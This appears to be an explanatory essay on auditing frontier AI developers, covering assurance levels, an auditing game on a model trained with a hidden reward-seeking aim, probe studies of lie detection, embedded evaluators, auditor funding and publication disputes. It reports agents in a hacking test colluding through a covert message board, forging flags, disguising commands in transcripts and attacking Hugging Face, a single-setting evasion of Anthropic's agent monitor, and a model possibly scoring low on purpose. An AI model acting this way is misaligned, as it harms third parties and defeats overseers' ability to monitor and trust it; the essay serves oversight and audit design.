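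| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same with fewer assumptions and wider coverage | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that it never rewards a model's reasoning. At the lowest level, an auditor might accept the developer's description of its reward code. At the next level, the auditor might read the code and question the engineers who wrote it. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that the developer actually ran this code.

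Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. An auditor would examine the company's security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions, as well as the models it sells.

### A model with a planted secret

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a flaw deliberately put into a model. They trained a language model on invented documents about the errors of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these errors. It developed a hidden aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and it also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents.

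Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

The game is good evidence that privileged access can matter, but only one team went without it. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each one helped. The training data included documents about the errors that the model exploited, which gave the teams something to search for. If a model picked up an unwanted aim through reinforcement learning, its developer might have no document that describes that aim.

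### How much access, data and computation an auditor needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used a probe as the auditor. A probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to carry out one audit task. They separately varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries the probe could use and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

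| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| **Queries the probe could use** | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
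| **Size of the probe (adjustable numbers)** | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as "interview" and "reject". With the least access, the probe received only the decision or the reply. At the next level, it received the numerical score behind the decision, or the probabilities of the words in the reply. It then had access to the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

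**Fairness.** The quantity to estimate was

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The gap is the difference between two averages, so averages of 0.60 and 0.45 give a gap of 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to inspect the internals. New York's hiring audits measure something similar. Their main weaknesses were missing reports and poor enforcement, which access to the software's internals would not have fixed.

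**Manipulation.** Here a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar query on which the model had reached the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Given only the decision, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the query the model actually received. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

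These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so the probe still missed a lot. The simulated developer also handed over real calculations from the wrong query. A developer that invented calculations would have more work to do but might be harder to catch.

**Lying.** The probe learned from transcripts in which some models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The table gives average AUROC:

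| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, having thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for lacking access to a hidden layer. Beyond the layer nearest the output, each additional layer raised the probe's score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035. Using the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so full access helped much more with Mistral.

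The results were much worse for other kinds of lie, such as when a model denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. When models lied by choosing a different answer from their usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to about 0.5. Hidden layers worsened detection of this kind of lie, and more training data usually lowered scores on unfamiliar lies. The probe may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than when it is lying.

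Even a probe that scores 0.99 can flag many more honest replies than lies if lies are rare. Such a probe might catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. Among a million replies with 1,000 lies, it would catch 950 lies and raise 49,950 false alarms.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computation together for each kind of audit. A company that refuses to open its model could sometimes offer more queries instead. The study's figures are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The experiments also went no further than hidden layers, so they don't measure the value of the weights and training data that the winning teams had in the auditing game.

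### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next:

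1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. In a shared store of software packages, they noticed traces of other agents, from which OpenAI had meant to isolate them.
2. On 8 July one agent set up a message board by creating folders in the store. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.
3. The agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task.
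4. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to replace the target program, alter their transcripts or tamper with the grading.
5. On 11 July this search led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The scorer apparently made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

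The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues set out the terms in their report:

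| Term | What applied |
|---|---|
| Length | Six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits, after an original plan for two days |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, on the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Excluded | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
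| Access to the main model | None; OpenAI had also withdrawn it from its own researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

OpenAI itself requested the question about the test's contribution. The exclusion of training matters most here because Meinke's suggestion that reward-seeking caused the attack is a claim about what training taught the agents, which the investigators had no mandate to examine.

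The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the rest are paraphrased. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions it mentions. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, and the investigators neither saw OpenAI's account in advance nor checked its claims.

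An auditor who relies on a company's records also has to check what is missing from them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided about 1,200, some of them duplicates. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

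The agents had also interfered with the records, disguising at least one command as another in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

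### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who already worked inside OpenAI might have started sooner and known which records to ask for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

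They wanted evaluators to begin with the monitoring of agents that a company uses internally, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of its models throughout their development. The main terms would be:

- Evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors see, and the company must give a reason for any refusal.
- They work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.
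- The company may remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators disclose whether a removal affects their conclusions.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.

A trial in March 2026 gives some idea of what such access can reveal. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be reviewed. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Reading a document describing the monitor or testing the model alone would probably not have revealed it.

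The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators in September. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Few organisations have the skills for this work, so it could draw staff away from testing models before release. An evaluator who sits among a company's engineers for years may also come to see their habits as normal.

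### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Embedded evaluators work at a developer's invitation, but SB 315 in Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Every year they must also hire a third party to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements for these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a framework but no such audit.

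This kind of audit can catch a company that breaks a clear promise, but many promises are vague. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' policies on outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will involve external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will do so "when available and feasible". Such wording leaves an auditor little to check, as do vague frameworks under California's law.

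Financial auditors avoid much of this problem because they apply accounting standards that their client didn't write. Brundage and colleagues similarly want AI auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They also want auditors to choose their own measures. This requires some agreement on best practice. Without it, a strict auditor and a lenient one could both defend their conclusions, and developers would have a reason to hire the lenient one.

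### Certified breast implants with the wrong gel

A precise standard doesn't help if the auditor sees only what the company has prepared. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. European law required PIP to have its quality system certified by a private body, and the company hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. PIP's documents specified an approved medical gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections.

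TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and it never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021 a French appeal court found that one certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had been negligent. EU rules now require some unannounced inspections.

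Two simple checks might have exposed PIP. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in an implant from a hospital shelf, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen. An inspector could also have compared the company's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the first check is testing the model that customers actually use. The second might mean comparing the company's computing bills with the training runs in its records. A large gap could indicate undisclosed training.

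### Who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid the body that certified it, and AI developers are starting to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They are also commercial partners, having formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report could therefore hurt sales of a product that Faculty's parent company promotes.

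Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $40 million a year with five years to run, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Publishing the report has an expected cost of

0.3 × 5 × $40 million = $60 million

even if nobody at the developer ever mentions the contract. The cost disappears if the money comes from a common fund that no single developer can withdraw. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

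METR refuses payment, but its investigation at OpenAI still depended on free use of OpenAI's models and on OpenAI's goodwill. Evaluators can also face doubts about their beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI.

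Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They would also impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. In American banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. Another proposal is a non-profit body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

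### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the talks who said both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

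The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. An evaluator working on site may overhear a conversation or see a system unrelated to the audit. Proposed safeguards include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues also describe a legal worry, that an AI developer could create evidence against itself by inviting scrutiny and could avoid this by refusing. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

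These reasons are genuine, but Reuters reports that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, details of a training reward could help a competitor train a better model and also explain why the developer's current model cheats.

Both companies described their positions to Reuters in milder terms, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

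If developers had a right to approve reports, the public would see a biased sample, like the published results of New York's hiring audits. Suppose four of ten audits find a serious flaw and the developer blocks three of those four reports. The public would see seven reports, six of them favourable. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would have much the same effect unless the evaluator could at least announce that the audit had taken place.

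### When a sound procedure stops working

Even an honest, well-funded audit of procedures can mislead if the next model differs from earlier ones. A developer may have followed the same procedure for ten safe models, but the eleventh is usually more capable than any of them.

The breach at Hugging Face shows how this can happen. The shared package store was not designed to keep its users apart. That mattered little while agents only installed packages from it, but they began to communicate through it once they were able and inclined to. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. An auditor might have been right to approve the same arrangement earlier, for weaker agents.

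Tools for inspecting internals have a similar weakness, since the lie-detecting probes did badly on lies unlike those they were trained on. A developer could also check a probe carefully on one model and then rely on it for a successor that represents the same information differently.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding that agents can't escape from a sandbox might apply only to models that score below a certain level on a hacking test. The developer would have to run that test on each new model. A model that deliberately scored low could keep an outdated finding in force.
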